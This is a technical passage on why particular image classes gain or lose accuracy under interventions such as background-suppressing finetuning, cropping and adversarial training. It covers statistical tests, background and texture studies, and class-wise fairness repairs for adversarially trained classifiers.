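| Test set | Class | Answers after finetuning |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-A | Pool table | Bucket, Egyptian cat, running shoe |
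| ImageNet-A | Breastplate | T-shirt, cuirass |
| ImageNet-V2 | Breastplate | Cuirass, cuirass, cuirass |
| ImageNet-V2 | Miniature poodle | Toy poodle, toy poodle, Lhasa apso |

The pool tables are the best evidence for the proposed cause. Each picture has another object in front of the table, and after finetuning the model named that object instead. It identified the cat and the shoe correctly but labeled a hat "bucket", with "hat" as its second-ranked prediction. A model that had learned to ignore whatever is behind the main object would make this kind of mistake. The cat and shoe pictures also have a label problem, because a multi-label annotation would probably accept both the object and the table.

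The breastplate images do not support the proposed cause. Breastplates and cuirasses appear in the same museums and on the same costumed people, so ignoring the background does not favor either label. Four of the five new answers are "cuirass", which suggests that the boundary between these two ambiguous classes shifted. There is only one T-shirt image, which is too little to interpret.

The poodles look like another shifted border between similar breeds. But toy and miniature poodles differ mainly in size, and in a photograph the furniture and people around a dog indicate its size. Someone who favors the background explanation could also count the poodles as support. Nobody would have predicted this from the method, though, and it is easy to find a similar explanation for almost any class.

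Chefer and colleagues also cite the relevance maps, which mostly lie on the object after finetuning. This is weak evidence that the change in the maps caused the new answers, because finetuning trained the maps to lie on the object and we would expect them to do so either way.

### Why the lists are weak evidence

Chefer and colleagues interpreted their lists after seeing them. Gains for small objects and losses for context-dependent classes both fit the theory. A class that fits neither pattern may have few images, or its new label may be reasonable. With all these explanations available, hardly any result could count against the theory.

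The opposite prediction, that classes with small objects would lose accuracy, would have seemed just as natural. A small object leaves more room for a misleading background, so suppressing the background should help. But it also shows less detail, so the model may need the surroundings to recognise it.

The number of listed classes that fit a theory means little unless we know what share of all classes fit it. Suppose six of the ten most harmed classes are easier to recognise in context. If half of all ImageNet classes are easier to recognise in context, ten classes chosen at random will include at least six of them 38% of the time.

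The same class may also lose accuracy under interventions that work differently. Miniature poodle is among the classes that random crops harmed most, as measured with the corrected ReaL labels, although cropping does not train a model to ignore backgrounds. Some classes may be fragile because they closely resemble another class, in which case any change to the network can harm them.

Existing charts can be used to test the theory with little work. The ImageNet chart shows 50 gaining and 50 losing classes. Someone who has not seen it could receive the 100 names in random order, with a few training pictures of each, and use the theory to guess which list each class came from. Random guessing would get 60 or more right only about 3% of the time. A good score would show that the theory has some predictive power for the extreme classes, but not that it holds for the rest of the thousand.

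### Scoring every class in advance

A better test uses all classes and fixes the predictions beforehand.

1. Measure how much of the picture the object usually fills. Chefer and colleagues took their masks from ImageNet-S, which outlines the object in ten training images for each of 919 ImageNet classes, so the measurements are available for most classes.
2. Measure how much the unmodified model depends on the background of each class, using images that will not appear in the test.
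3. Write down the expected direction. Here, classes with small objects should gain, and classes that depend on their background should lose.
4. Regress the class changes on the two scores, giving more weight to classes with more test images.
5. Shuffle the scores among the classes many times and repeat the regression, to see what slopes chance produces.
6. Repeat the analysis on the null runs, on a second test set and on a second model.

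The obvious measurement for the second step is the model's accuracy on pictures without the object. *Are We Recognizing the Jaguar or Its Background?* (2026), a study of software that identifies individual jaguars, explains that simply blanking out the animal leaves a jaguar-shaped hole, which reveals its pose and how the photographer framed it. The researchers therefore used an image generator to fill the hole with plausible background, then divided the software's score on these pictures by its score on the animal alone. A low ratio means the software relies little on the background. The same ratio, calculated from a class's accuracies, could serve as the score for that class.

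The regression for class $c$ is

$$d_c=\beta_0+\beta_1 s_c+\beta_2 b_c+\varepsilon_c,\qquad w_c=\frac{1}{\tau^2+f/n_c},$$

where $d_c$ is the class change, $s_c$ the object size, $b_c$ the background dependence and $w_c$ the weight. As before, $f/n_c$ is the noise variance, but $\tau^2$ is now only the true variance that the scores do not explain. Weighting by $n_c$ alone would let a few very large classes decide the result, although each may have peculiarities of its own.

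This invented example has only one score, for background dependence, which runs from 0 to 10. The flip rate is 10% and $\tau^2$ is 16 squared points.

| Class | Images | Background dependence | Class change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hammer | 100 | 1 | +6 |
| Teapot | 100 | 3 | +5 |
| Tractor | 100 | 6 | −1 |
| Snorkel | 100 | 8 | −4 |
| Violin | 10 | 2 | −10 |
| Umbrella | 10 | 4 | +20 |
| Tent | 10 | 7 | +10 |
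| Canoe | 10 | 9 | 0 |

Umbrella, tent and violin have only ten images each, and their changes amount to one or two photographs. A ranked list would still put umbrella and tent at the top and violin at the bottom. Because tent and violin go against the theory, the list would look like evidence that backgrounds have nothing to do with the changes. An unweighted regression gives a slope of −0.3 points per unit of background dependence. Weighting the large classes by 1/26 and the small ones by 1/116 gives a slope of −1.0.

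To test the slope while controlling for class size, we can shuffle the scores separately within the four large classes and the four small ones. Of the 24 × 24 = 576 possible arrangements, 60 give a slope at least as negative as the observed one, so the p-value is 0.10. Eight classes are too few to tell whether the slope is due to chance. With 100 classes of each size and a similar spread of scores, the standard error would be about 0.17, so a slope of −1.0 would be nearly six standard errors from zero.

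Starting accuracy can distort the regression. Classes with small objects probably start lower and so have more room to gain under any intervention. Adding starting accuracy as a third score helps, but the analyst should measure it on images not used to measure the gains and losses. Otherwise, regression to the mean would create a false link between high starting accuracy and losses.

If the null runs show the same slope, the relevance loss is not its cause. Repeating the analysis with other models and images shows how widely the result holds. *A Hard Background Pairing Transfers across Classifiers and Images* (2026) pastes objects onto backgrounds cropped from other photographs. It resamples both the classifiers and the images 2,000 times to calculate the uncertainty of its correlations, so the uncertainty accounts for the choice of both.

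### The trained and untrained classes

Chefer and colleagues finetuned on images from only 500 classes, which allows a comparison that does not depend on interpreting class names. The table gives the changes in accuracy for the three base-sized models.

| Model | ImageNet, trained / untrained | ImageNet-A, trained / untrained | ObjectNet, trained / untrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 0.0 / −2.4 | +8.1 / +8.1 | +7.5 / +6.4 |
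| AugReg-B | 0.0 / −2.6 | +7.7 / +6.9 | +5.8 / +5.4 |
| DeiT-B | 0.0 / −0.6 | +3.5 / +5.0 | +3.9 / +5.0 |

The preprint by Chefer and colleagues and the published supplement label the two ImageNet rows for AugReg-B in opposite ways. The model appears to lose accuracy on the trained classes in the preprint, the opposite of ViT-B, but on the untrained classes in the supplement. Two checks support the supplement. First, both versions report an average ImageNet change of 0 for the trained classes and −1.9 for the others, which is possible only with the supplement's labels. Second, the trained classes were the easier half for ViT-B and DeiT-B before finetuning, and AugReg-B lost no accuracy on the half that was easier for it (85.0% against 83.8%). The same checks support the supplement for ImageNet-A and ObjectNet, but they suggest that it swaps the AugReg-B labels for ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch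 and ImageNet-V2.

On ImageNet-A and ObjectNet, classes without any finetuning images gained about as much as the 500 classes that had them. The models therefore cannot have improved mainly by learning more about those 500 classes from the 1,500 finetuning images. Finetuning changed the network as a whole, which fits a general tendency to ignore backgrounds but would also fit any other network-wide change.

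The loss on ordinary ImageNet images needs a different explanation. If it came only from giving up useful background cues, both the trained and untrained classes should lose accuracy. Chefer and colleagues expected the trained classes to do better because the finetuning images represented them. Finetuning may have protected these classes, or it may have made the model more likely to predict them for any image. Confusion rates would help distinguish these explanations. If the model newly misclassifies images of untrained classes mainly as trained ones, it has become biased towards the trained classes.

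This also affects the lists of gaining and losing classes. On ImageNet, a class that supplied no finetuning images starts 2.4 points behind one that did, for a reason that may be unrelated to its background. The regression should therefore include a variable for this.

The halves may also differ in content. For most experiments, Chefer and colleagues trained on the first 500 classes in ImageNet-S. The usual ImageNet order begins with nearly 400 classes of animals, so if ImageNet-S follows it, the trained half contains most of the animals and the untrained half consists mainly of objects. They also repeated the experiment with randomly drawn classes. Separate results for the trained and untrained classes in those runs would show whether the drop in ImageNet accuracy depends on which classes were used for training or on the type of class.

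### Attributes of images instead of classes

A class is a crude stand-in for an attribute like object size, because every class contains both large and small objects. *ImageNet-X* (Idrissi, Bouchacourt and colleagues, 2022) labels individual images instead. For each of the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, a trained annotator compared the image with three typical images of its class, the ones ResNet-50 had classified correctly with the most confidence. The annotator ticked every difference that applied from a list of 16, including pose, background, colour, a smaller object and an object partly outside the frame. The researchers then used the annotator's written comments to pick one main difference for each image.

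They measured a model's weakness with the error ratio,

$$\text{error ratio}=\frac{1-\text{accuracy on images with the attribute}}{1-\text{overall accuracy}} .$$

A ratio of 2 means that the model's error rate on these images is twice its average. Idrissi and colleagues used this ratio to test whether three common augmentations affect only the attributes they are meant to affect. They trained ResNet-50 several times at each of several augmentation strengths.

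| Augmentation | Error ratio falls for | Error ratio rises for |
|---|---|---|
| Random crops | Pose, partial view, pattern | Subcategory (an unusual breed or type) |
| Colour jitter (random changes of colour and brightness) | Colour, brightness | Pose |
| Blur | Texture, subcategory | Pose |

Augmentations improve performance on the attributes they target, as expected, but they also change performance on unrelated ones. Altering colours, for example, can make a network worse at handling unusual poses, although there is no obvious reason why it should. A class on the losing list may therefore have lost accuracy through a side effect that is not part of the theory behind the intervention.

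Part of these side effects may be arithmetic. The error ratios, weighted by how common each attribute is, must average 1, so when one falls, others must rise. Pose is the main difference in about 30% of the images. Suppose the error rate is 24% for every attribute, and an augmentation lowers it to 18% for pose and leaves the others unchanged. The overall error rate falls to 22.2%, and the error ratio for every other attribute rises from 1 to 1.08, although the network makes no new errors. Plain error rates for each attribute would show whether colour jitter actually makes the network worse on pose.

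Error rates for rare attributes are as noisy as those for small classes. Brighter lighting is the main difference in only 45 images, so one error changes its error rate by more than 2 percentage points. Label accuracy also matters, since Idrissi and colleagues found that the original ImageNet labels are least accurate for the attributes on which the best models do worst.

These annotations would allow a direct test of the relevance-map method. Annotators marked the object as smaller than usual in 2,866 images and the background as unusual in 35,467. If the method works as intended, images with either mark should gain more than images of the same class without it. At a flip rate of 10%, the standard deviation of the difference in gain would be about 0.6 points for object size and 0.3 for background. Comparing images within a class also avoids confusing the effects of object size and background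 with other differences between classes. Dogs, for example, vary more than other classes in pose and background and less in colour.

### Changing the background and keeping the object

Photographs with unusual backgrounds may also be unusual in other ways. Changing only the background of the same photograph removes most of these other differences. *Concept Regions Matter* (Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi, 2025) tested CLIP this way. CLIP is a family of models that classify an image by comparing it with written class names. The study took 50 photographs from each of 33 ImageNet classes and used an image editor to place each object in 20 settings, such as a beach, a kitchen or a railway track.

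The accuracy of one CLIP model, ViT-B/16, fell by 23.8 points on average, but the drop varied widely by class. Alligator lizard, slug and water ouzel lost more than 50 points, while chimpanzee, sea anemone and warplane lost little or nothing. The result for the water ouzel, a bird that feeds in streams, fits the intuition that some animals are recognised by their habitat. The sea anemone is a counterexample, because almost every photograph of one is taken underwater, yet the model recognised it in a living room. Perhaps anemones usually fill the frame and leave little background to change. Someone scoring classes by name would probably have put the anemone near the top for background dependence, which is a good reason to measure the scores instead.

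Each class has 1,000 images but only 50 different objects, so the class results are less precise than they would be with 1,000 different objects. A loss of 50 points is far too large to be chance, but the order of classes in the middle of the list is uncertain.

Agarwal and colleagues then made other changes to the images with new backgrounds. They also sorted the errors by cause. To do this, they blocked groups of image patches from the model's attention and measured how much this weakened the match with the predicted class name. They counted an error as background-driven if the most important patches lay mainly on the background. They counted a remaining error as fine-grained if the model chose a visually similar class.

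| Change to the image | Accuracy | Background-driven share of errors | Fine-grained share of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| New background only | 52.2% | 15.6% | 43.7% |
| And mirrored left to right | 52.3% | 13.8% | 48.2% |
| And rotated | 42.6% | 16.0% | 45.1% |
| And turned upside down | 35.2% | 14.2% | 37.9% |
| And seen from another viewpoint | 26.1% | 16.8% | 31.3% |
| And with a smaller object | 25.0% | 33.9% | 23.7% |

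When the object is smaller, the share of errors caused by the background doubles, which supports the idea behind Chefer and colleagues' prediction that suppressing the background helps models classify small objects. A new viewpoint lowers accuracy almost as much as a smaller object does but does not raise that share, so accuracy on unfamiliar images can fall for reasons other than the background.

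Different image alterations also harm different classes. Zebra lost almost 30 points when the object was smaller, but about 5 on average under the other alterations. Sea anemone lost more than 50 points under one alteration, but 10 on average. A list of losing classes from one test set may therefore be a poor guide to which classes lose on another test set.

The share of errors counted as background-driven probably understates the role of backgrounds. Suppose the model relies on the stream to distinguish a water ouzel from other dark birds. When the edit replaces the stream with a kitchen, the model labels the ouzel a bulbul, and the important patches lie on the bird. The method counts this as a fine-grained error, although the missing stream caused it. The drop in accuracy after the edit is better evidence of dependence on the background than a map of important patches. But the drop also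 includes the effect of any damage the editor did to the object, and the study has no control images in which the editor redrew the original setting.

Background dependence also differs between models. The barn spider class lost about 20% of its accuracy with ViT-B/16 and about 80% with ViT-B/32, which divides the picture into larger patches. Most classes behaved similarly across models, so Agarwal and colleagues attribute the effects mainly to the classes and the training data. For a regression, it is still safer to measure background-dependence scores on the model that the intervention will change.

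### Texture and shape

The same approach applies to interventions meant to make models rely on shape instead of texture, but the result depends on how strong the edits are. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) removed texture with a smoothing filter and disrupted local shape by cutting pictures into squares and shuffling the squares. On average, ImageNet classes kept 62% of their accuracy without texture and 24% after the shuffling. 88% of classes depended more on local shape than on texture, with exceptions including stingray, bath towel and bolete (a mushroom).

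*Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* (2026) objects that two such edits may remove different amounts of useful information. It matched a blur and a distortion by how much each reduced the differences between categories. All five convolutional networks it tested then lost more accuracy from the blur, which suggests that they rely more on texture than on shape.

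The share of classes classed as relying on shape depends on how the researchers set the filters. A regression needs only the order of the classes under a single edit, which is probably more stable. Repeating the scoring at two or three filter strengths would show whether that order holds. If an intervention weakens reliance on texture, classes such as bath towel and bolete should lose accuracy relative to the rest.

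### What would count as causal evidence

Even a clear slope on a second test set is only a correlation across classes. Stronger evidence comes from changing the proposed cause and checking whether the classes predicted to gain or lose accuracy do so. One way to do this is to remove part of the intervention. Chefer and colleagues removed the background and foreground losses in turn and reported average results, including on SI-Score, a synthetic test set that varies an object's position, rotation and size.

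| Finetuning loss | ViT-B: ImageNet-A | Object position | ImageNet-R | DeiT-B: ImageNet-A | Object position | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | +8.1 | +5.3 | +2.5 | +4.3 | +2.1 | +1.5 |
| Without the background loss | +3.1 | +1.6 | +2.1 | +0.3 | −1.8 | −0.4 |
| Without the foreground loss | +8.1 | +5.9 | +0.5 | +5.0 | +2.8 | +1.7 |

*Change in accuracy from the original model, in points.*

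In both models, removing the background loss eliminates most of the gain on ImageNet-A and on objects in unusual positions, while removing the foreground loss leaves most of it. This is good evidence that the background loss causes these gains. The cause is less clear for ImageNet-R, where the foreground loss produces most of the gain for ViT-B but none for DeiT-B.

The same runs could test the explanation that the class lists reflect harm to context-dependent classes from suppressing backgrounds. For each class, the analyst would subtract the accuracy change without the background loss term from the change with the full loss. If the explanation is right, this difference should be most negative for the classes with the highest background scores. If pool table and breastplate lose as much accuracy without the background term, that term is not the reason for their decline.

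Editing the test images is a more direct check. *ForAug* (2025) describes a training method that cuts out objects and pastes them onto three kinds of background: the object's own with the hole filled in, one from another picture of the same class, and one from a picture of any class. These backgrounds would also suit a test. The object's own background would be the control, because it involves the same cutting and pasting without a change of scene.

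In the opening example, accuracy on snowplows fell from 85% to 73%. Suppose an analyst pastes the 100 snowplows back onto their own backgrounds and onto backgrounds from other classes, and that the pasting itself doesn't lower accuracy.

| Model | Own background | Other backgrounds | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the intervention | 85% | 55% | 30 |
| After, if it relies less on backgrounds | 73% | 67% | 6 |
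| After, if something else went wrong | 73% | 43% | 30 |

Both outcomes give the same class change on ordinary photographs, but they differ in the gap. If 18% of the images flip in each version, the change in the gap has a standard deviation of about 6 points, so a fall of 24 points would be clear even for this one class. Detecting smaller effects would require groups of classes, chosen by their background scores before the intervention.

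Wrong answers provide a further check on the mechanism. Agarwal and colleagues show CLIP mistaking a barn spider on a beach for a crab, and a small elephant beside a railway track for a freight car. If an intervention reduces reliance on backgrounds, errors like these, which match the new background, should become rarer, while confusions such as breastplate with cuirass should stay about as common.

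## Deciding whether and how to repair a harmed class

A repair aimed at one class changes the network for all of them. Before attempting one, an analyst needs to know how certain the harm is, what an error on that class costs, and how much accuracy the repair takes from other classes. Let $s_c$ be the share of images in use that belong to class $c$, $k_c$ the cost of an error on one of them, and $\Delta_c$ the change in accuracy that the repair brings. The repair is worth making when

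$$\sum_c s_c\,k_c\,\Delta_c>0 .$$

Suppose 1% of the pictures from a city's cameras show snowplows, and a repair would raise accuracy on snowplows by 10 points and lower accuracy on everything else by 0.2 points. Overall accuracy would gain 0.01 × 10 = 0.10 points and lose 0.99 × 0.2 ≈ 0.20 points, so the repair is worthwhile only if missing a snowplow is at least about twice as bad as another error. If half of the measured harm was due to chance and the repair restores only 5 points, missing a snowplow has to be about four times as bad. The calculation should include the other classes because a network can reach 100% accuracy on snowplows by labeling every picture a snowplow.

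Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness*, measured such a trade-off on CIFAR-10. They trained ordinary networks and multiplied the loss on cats, usually the class with the lowest accuracy, by up to 100. The last two columns are calculated from their figures.

| Weight on cats | Cat accuracy | Overall accuracy | Average of the other nine classes | Cost of a missed cat at which the weight pays |
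|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83.7% | 92.9% | 93.9% | |
| 10 | 84.1% | 90.8% | 91.5% | about 50 other errors |
| 20 | 84.6% | 89.1% | 89.6% | about 40 |
| 50 | 93.1% | 80.2% | 78.8% | about 15 |
| 100 | 97.0% | 60.9% | 56.9% | about 25 |

At the two lower weights, the model classified four and nine more of the 1,000 cat images correctly, which could easily be chance. Even at the best rate in the table, it lost about 15 correct classifications in other classes for each one it gained in cats. A simple weight on the loss is therefore an inefficient repair, and the losses appear only in the results for the other classes.

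### Two repairs for random cropping

Random crops lower accuracy on some ImageNet classes, and the obvious remedy is to stop cropping the training pictures of those classes. Balestriero and colleagues tried this without success. Kirichenko and colleagues repeated the attempt and compared it with a repair that changes different classes:

1. For every class, count the false positives (images of other classes that receive its label) at each crop strength.
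2. Pick the 10, 30 or 50 classes whose false positives rise most under the strongest crops.
3. For each of them, choose the crop strength that gives the fewest false positives and false negatives together.
4. Keep the strongest crops for all other classes and train a new network from scratch.

| Cropping during training | All classes | 50 most harmed classes | Other 950 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest for every class | 76.8% | 53.9% | 78.0% |
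| Milder for every class | 74.7% | 59.1% | 75.5% |
| None for the harmed classes | 76.1% | 43.0% | 77.9% |
| Softened for 10 classes that attract false positives | 76.7% | 55.0% | 77.8% |
| Softened for 30 such classes | 76.7% | 55.5% | 77.8% |
| Softened for 50 such classes | 76.7% | 56.3% | 77.8% |

The second repair works because it changes the pictures that cause the confusion, such as the close crops of cars that lead the network to label wheels as "car". The first repair leaves those crops in the training set and also gives the network less varied pictures of wheels.

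This explains why the first repair failed to help, but hardly why the harmed classes lost another 11 points. Image size may have contributed. Kirichenko and colleagues trained on images 176 pixels wide and tested on images 224 pixels wide, so objects in whole images cover more pixels in the test than in training. A wheel in a test image may therefore resemble the enlarged crops, which always carried the labels of other classes during training. Balestriero and colleagues suggested more generally that cropping most of the training set biases the whole network, which also affects the uncropped classes.

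Using milder crops for only the 50 harmed classes gave them a little under half the gain they would have had from milder crops for every class. The model classified about 60 more test images correctly in those classes but about 114 fewer in the other 950, so overall accuracy fell by 0.1 points. The change therefore makes sense only for someone who needs accuracy on the harmed classes enough to accept more errors overall.

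The gain of 2.4 points is also somewhat overstated. Kirichenko and colleagues chose the 50 harmed classes because they did badly under the strongest crops, and the baseline of 53.9% comes from the same images and apparently the same runs. Some of these classes were unlucky in those runs and would have improved in new ones without any repair. Judging by the run-to-run noise, this could account for half a point to a point of the gain. Bad luck in the original runs cannot explain why accuracy kept rising as the repair covered 10, 30 and then 50 classes, since all three results come from new runs. Kirichenko and colleagues also used the same validation images to decide which crops to soften and how much, which could inflate the gain even in new runs. Choosing on half of the images and scoring on the other half would show how much of the gain carries over to new images.

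Two further results support the repair. When Kirichenko and colleagues chose and scored the classes with the ReaL labels, softening the crops for 50 classes raised the harmed group's accuracy from 70.7% to 72.2%. For a small vision transformer, softening them for only ten classes raised the harmed group's accuracy from 52.3% to 55.5%.

Kirichenko and colleagues also tried to repair a trained network without retraining it from scratch. They finetuned it for five more epochs with softened crops for ten classes, but accuracy on the harmed group fell from 53.9% to 53.4%. Finetuning with the usual crops gave the same result, so there is no sign that the softened crops had any effect. They suspect that the network had already memorised its training images. On this evidence, the repair requires a full new training run.

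### The class gaps in adversarial training

Adversarial training produces much larger differences between classes. It trains the network $f$ on images $x$ with labels $y$, after an attack has given each image the small alteration $\delta$ that raises the loss most:

$$\min_f\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\mathcal{L}\big(f(x+\delta),y\big)\Big].$$

The usual attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), repeatedly changes each pixel slightly in the direction that raises the loss, and cuts any total change larger than $\epsilon$ back to $\epsilon$. On CIFAR-10, $\epsilon$ is normally 8 on the 0-to-255 brightness scale. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the network labels correctly after an attack, and ordinary accuracy is the share it labels correctly without one.

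In *To be Robust or to be Fair* (2020), Xu, Liu and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 both ways and compared the two classes with the highest ordinary error and two with the lowest.

| Class | Ordinary accuracy, normal training | Ordinary accuracy, adversarial training | Class change | Robust accuracy, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 88.7% | 65.2% | −23.5 | 17.3% |
| Dog | 90.0% | 73.1% | −16.9 | 33.6% |
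| Ship | 96.5% | 93.6% | −2.9 | 59.2% |
| Automobile | 98.2% | 93.9% | −4.3 | 65.7% |

Without adversarial training, robust accuracy was zero in every class. Benz and colleagues found a similar pattern, with the weakest class about 30 points below the average in both ordinary and robust accuracy.

These gaps are far too large to be due to chance. With 1,000 test images per class, the standard error is at most 1.6 points for a class's accuracy and 2.2 points for the difference between two classes. A 30-point gap is more than 13 times the latter. If all ten classes had the same true accuracy, the lowest measured accuracy would typically be only two or three points below the average. The same classes also tend to be weak in different architectures. Benz and colleagues compared the class deviations of several architectures on CIFAR-10 and found cosine similarities above 0.93, where 1 means an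 identical pattern.

Whether adversarial training makes classes more unequal depends on how inequality is measured. The gap in ordinary accuracy between automobile and cat grew from 9.5 to 28.7 percentage points. But the ratio of the cat error rate to the automobile error rate fell from 6.3 to 5.7, so inequality shrank slightly by that measure. Between ship and dog, inequality grew by both measures. Xu and colleagues raise the same doubt when they ask whether the wider gap simply follows from lower average accuracy.

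### Difficult classes and close neighbours

Xu and colleagues answered with a mathematical example in which one class is harder because its images vary more. In a one-dimensional version, each image is a single number. The easy class centres on −2 with a standard deviation of 1, and the hard class centres on +2 with a standard deviation of 2. The classifier only chooses a boundary between them. An attacker can move each number by 1 towards the other class, which shifts the centres to −1 and +1 but leaves the spreads unchanged.

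| Boundary | Ordinary error, easy / hard | Error under attack, easy / hard |
|---|---|---|
| −0.34, best for ordinary images | 4.9% / 12.1% | 25.5% / 25.1% |
| +0.24, best under attack | 1.3% / 18.9% | 10.8% / 35.2% |

The classes overlap more under attack, and the compact easy class is denser in the overlap. Assigning more of the overlap to the easy class therefore minimizes the average error. Adversarial training lowers the average error under attack from 25% to 23%, but it raises the hard class's error both with and without an attack. Xu and colleagues prove the result for errors without an attack in any number of dimensions.

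The theory only partly matches real networks. It predicts that easy classes improve on ordinary images, but ships and automobiles, which are easy classes, lost accuracy too. The theory can explain why accuracy shifts from hard classes to easy ones, but not the general loss that comes with adversarial training.

The other main explanation is closeness to another class. *Fairness Through Robustness* (2020) points out that two classes can have similar accuracy even though one lies much nearer to a decision boundary, so a smaller alteration pushes its images across. Benz and colleagues attribute low accuracy on cats and dogs to the resemblance between them. In CIFAR-100, whose classes form 20 families such as people and reptiles, they found that most confusions are between classes in the same family.

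Robust accuracy on dogs is almost twice that on cats, whereas closeness between the two classes would, by itself, harm both about equally. Cats may also be the more varied class, in which case both explanations apply. Training on CIFAR-10 without dogs would show how much of the low accuracy on cats comes from their closeness to dogs.

### How the repairs work

Fair Robust Learning (FRL), the method of Xu and colleagues, starts from an adversarially trained network and sets aside 300 training images per class. It splits the robust error of each class into ordinary errors, which occur without an attack, and boundary errors, where the attack turns a right answer into a wrong one. It then repeats these steps:

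1. Measure both kinds of error in every class on the images set aside.
2. Find the classes whose error exceeds the average by more than a tolerance, such as 5 points.
3. For excess ordinary errors, raise the weight of the class in the loss.
4. For excess boundary errors, raise the weight of those errors or, in the version called "remargin", allow larger alterations to that class's training images.
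5. Train further with the new settings.

The larger alterations are necessary because weights only trade one type of error for another within a class. When Xu and colleagues gave the boundary errors of deer up to 4.5 times the usual weight, those errors fell but ordinary errors on deer rose. Larger alterations reduced the boundary errors without raising the ordinary ones. With both weights and larger alterations, robust accuracy in the weakest class rose from 17.3% to 30.5%, while average ordinary accuracy fell from 84.5% to 83.0%. The 300 images are few for checking a class against a 5-point tolerance. A class error of 50% has a standard error of 2.9 points, so a class that is truly average would exceed the tolerance about 4% of the time.

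Class-wise calibrated fair adversarial training (CFA) adjusts the attack for each class throughout training. It also averages the network's weights over time, with a check on the weakest classes.

*WAT* (2023) introduced worst-class adversarial training, which is set up as a game between two players. One trains the network, and the other weights the classes to make the loss as large as possible. After each round, the second player multiplies each class's weight by a factor that grows with that class's loss. If the factor is $e^{0.1\times\text{loss}}$, a class with a loss of 2 gains about 10% on a class with a loss of 1 in every round, and after ten rounds it has 2.7 times the weight. *DAFA* (2024) also changes weights and attack strengths, but according to how similar the classes are, so that a weak class gains mainly at the expense of the classes most similar to it.

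Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Class-wise Fair Adversarial Training via Anti-Bias Soft Label Distillation*, change the labels instead. In distillation, a small network learns from the probabilities that a larger one gives, for instance 73% cat and 27% dog. These are called soft labels, and a number called the temperature controls how soft they are. Dividing the larger network's scores by a temperature of 0.5 sharpens this label to 88% and 12%, while a temperature of 5 flattens it to 55% and 45%. Sharper labels train the small network harder on a class. After each pass over the data, the method (ABSLD) updates the temperature $\tau_k$ of class $k$:

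$$\tau_k\leftarrow\tau_k-\eta\,\frac{R_k-\bar R}{\max_j|R_j-\bar R|}.$$

Here $R_k$ is the small network's loss on the class, $\bar R$ the average over classes and $\eta$ the step size, initially 0.1. Classes with a high loss get sharper labels and those with a low loss get softer ones. In a simpler trial without a larger network, sharpening the labels of hard classes and softening those of easy ones also raised robust accuracy in the two hardest classes, from 24.2% to 30.2% and from 30.9% to 39.1%, while the average hardly changed.

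### What the repairs achieve and cost

Zhao and colleagues compared the methods on a ResNet-18 using AutoAttack, which combines several attacks and is harder to withstand than PGD alone. TRADES is a common form of adversarial training that also penalises any difference between the network's outputs for the original and altered images. RSLAD is the distillation method that ABSLD extends, and it makes no adjustments for classes. For CIFAR-100, the table gives the average for the weakest tenth of the classes instead of the figure for the single weakest class.

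| Method | CIFAR-10: ordinary average | CIFAR-10: robust average | CIFAR-10: weakest class, robust | CIFAR-100: robust average | CIFAR-100: weakest tenth, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 84.0% | 46.4% | 16.8% | 21.8% | 2.3% |
| TRADES | 81.5% | 48.2% | 25.9% | 23.6% | 3.2% |
| FRL | 82.3% | 46.5% | 28.1% | 21.1% | 2.8% |
| CFA | 78.6% | 50.4% | 26.7% | 25.8% | 4.9% |
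| WAT | 81.1% | 46.0% | 29.5% | 17.5% | 3.8% |
| DAFA | 82.1% | 48.1% | 29.0% | 25.2% | 4.0% |
| RSLAD | 82.9% | 51.3% | 25.5% | 26.5% | 3.7% |
| ABSLD | 83.0% | 50.3% | 31.0% | 25.4% | 5.6% |

The fairest comparison for ABSLD is with RSLAD, because both learn from a larger network and most of the other methods do not. Compared with RSLAD, ABSLD raised robust accuracy in the weakest CIFAR-10 class by 5.5 points (55 images) and lowered average robust accuracy by 1.0 point (100 images across the whole test set). On CIFAR-100, robust accuracy in the weakest tenth of classes rose from 37 to 56 images out of 1,000, so these classes still have almost no robustness after the repair.

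The differences between ABSLD, WAT and DAFA are too small to rank them reliably. Their worst-class robustness figures lie within 2 points of one another, and each has a standard error of about 1.4 points from the choice of images alone. For every method, Zhao and colleagues saved the checkpoint with the best combination of average and worst-class robustness. If they used the test images to choose it, the worst-class figures are somewhat too high.

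Other recent results show similar trade-offs. *Towards Fair Class-wise Robustness* (2025) reports clear gains for cat and deer and slight losses in some of the strong classes. In *FERD*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) distil a larger network into a smaller one using synthetic images instead of the original training data, and they generate more images of the classes on which the larger network is less robust. The weakest class received 31% of the images instead of 10%. This adjustment raised its robust accuracy under PGD from 34.6% to 38.6% and lowered average ordinary accuracy from 80.5% to 79.9%.

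The same network's accuracy on its weakest class was only 19.6% under AutoAttack, about half the PGD figure, so a repair can look much better under a weak attack than a strong one.

It may be possible to help weak classes without harming strong ones. *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2026) targets individual hard images rather than whole classes, and reports higher robustness in both the five easier and the five harder classes of CIFAR-10. But overall robustness under a strong attack rose only from 54.1% to at most 54.5%.

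### Measuring class robustness without attacks

Attacks take a lot of computing time, which discourages people from checking every class. Shah, Visavadiya and Padala (2026), in *GF-Score*, avoid them by using the network's confidence. For an image with the correct class $y$ and predicted probabilities $p$, the score is

$$g(x)=\sqrt{\pi/2}\;\max\Big\{p_y-\max_{j\ne y}p_j,\;0\Big\}.$$

This is a lower limit on how much an image must be altered to change the network's answer, measured as the square root of the summed squared pixel changes. An image the network gets wrong scores zero. Shah and colleagues average the scores by class to get a robustness profile, then use it to calculate the gap between the strongest and weakest class, the Gini coefficient (a standard measure of inequality), the weakest class's score, and an overall score that penalizes the gap.

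Cat was the weakest class in 13 of 17 CIFAR-10 networks trained for robustness, and dog was the weakest in the other four. Automobile was the strongest in ten. Because the networks were trained with different methods, Shah and colleagues attribute the pattern to the images.

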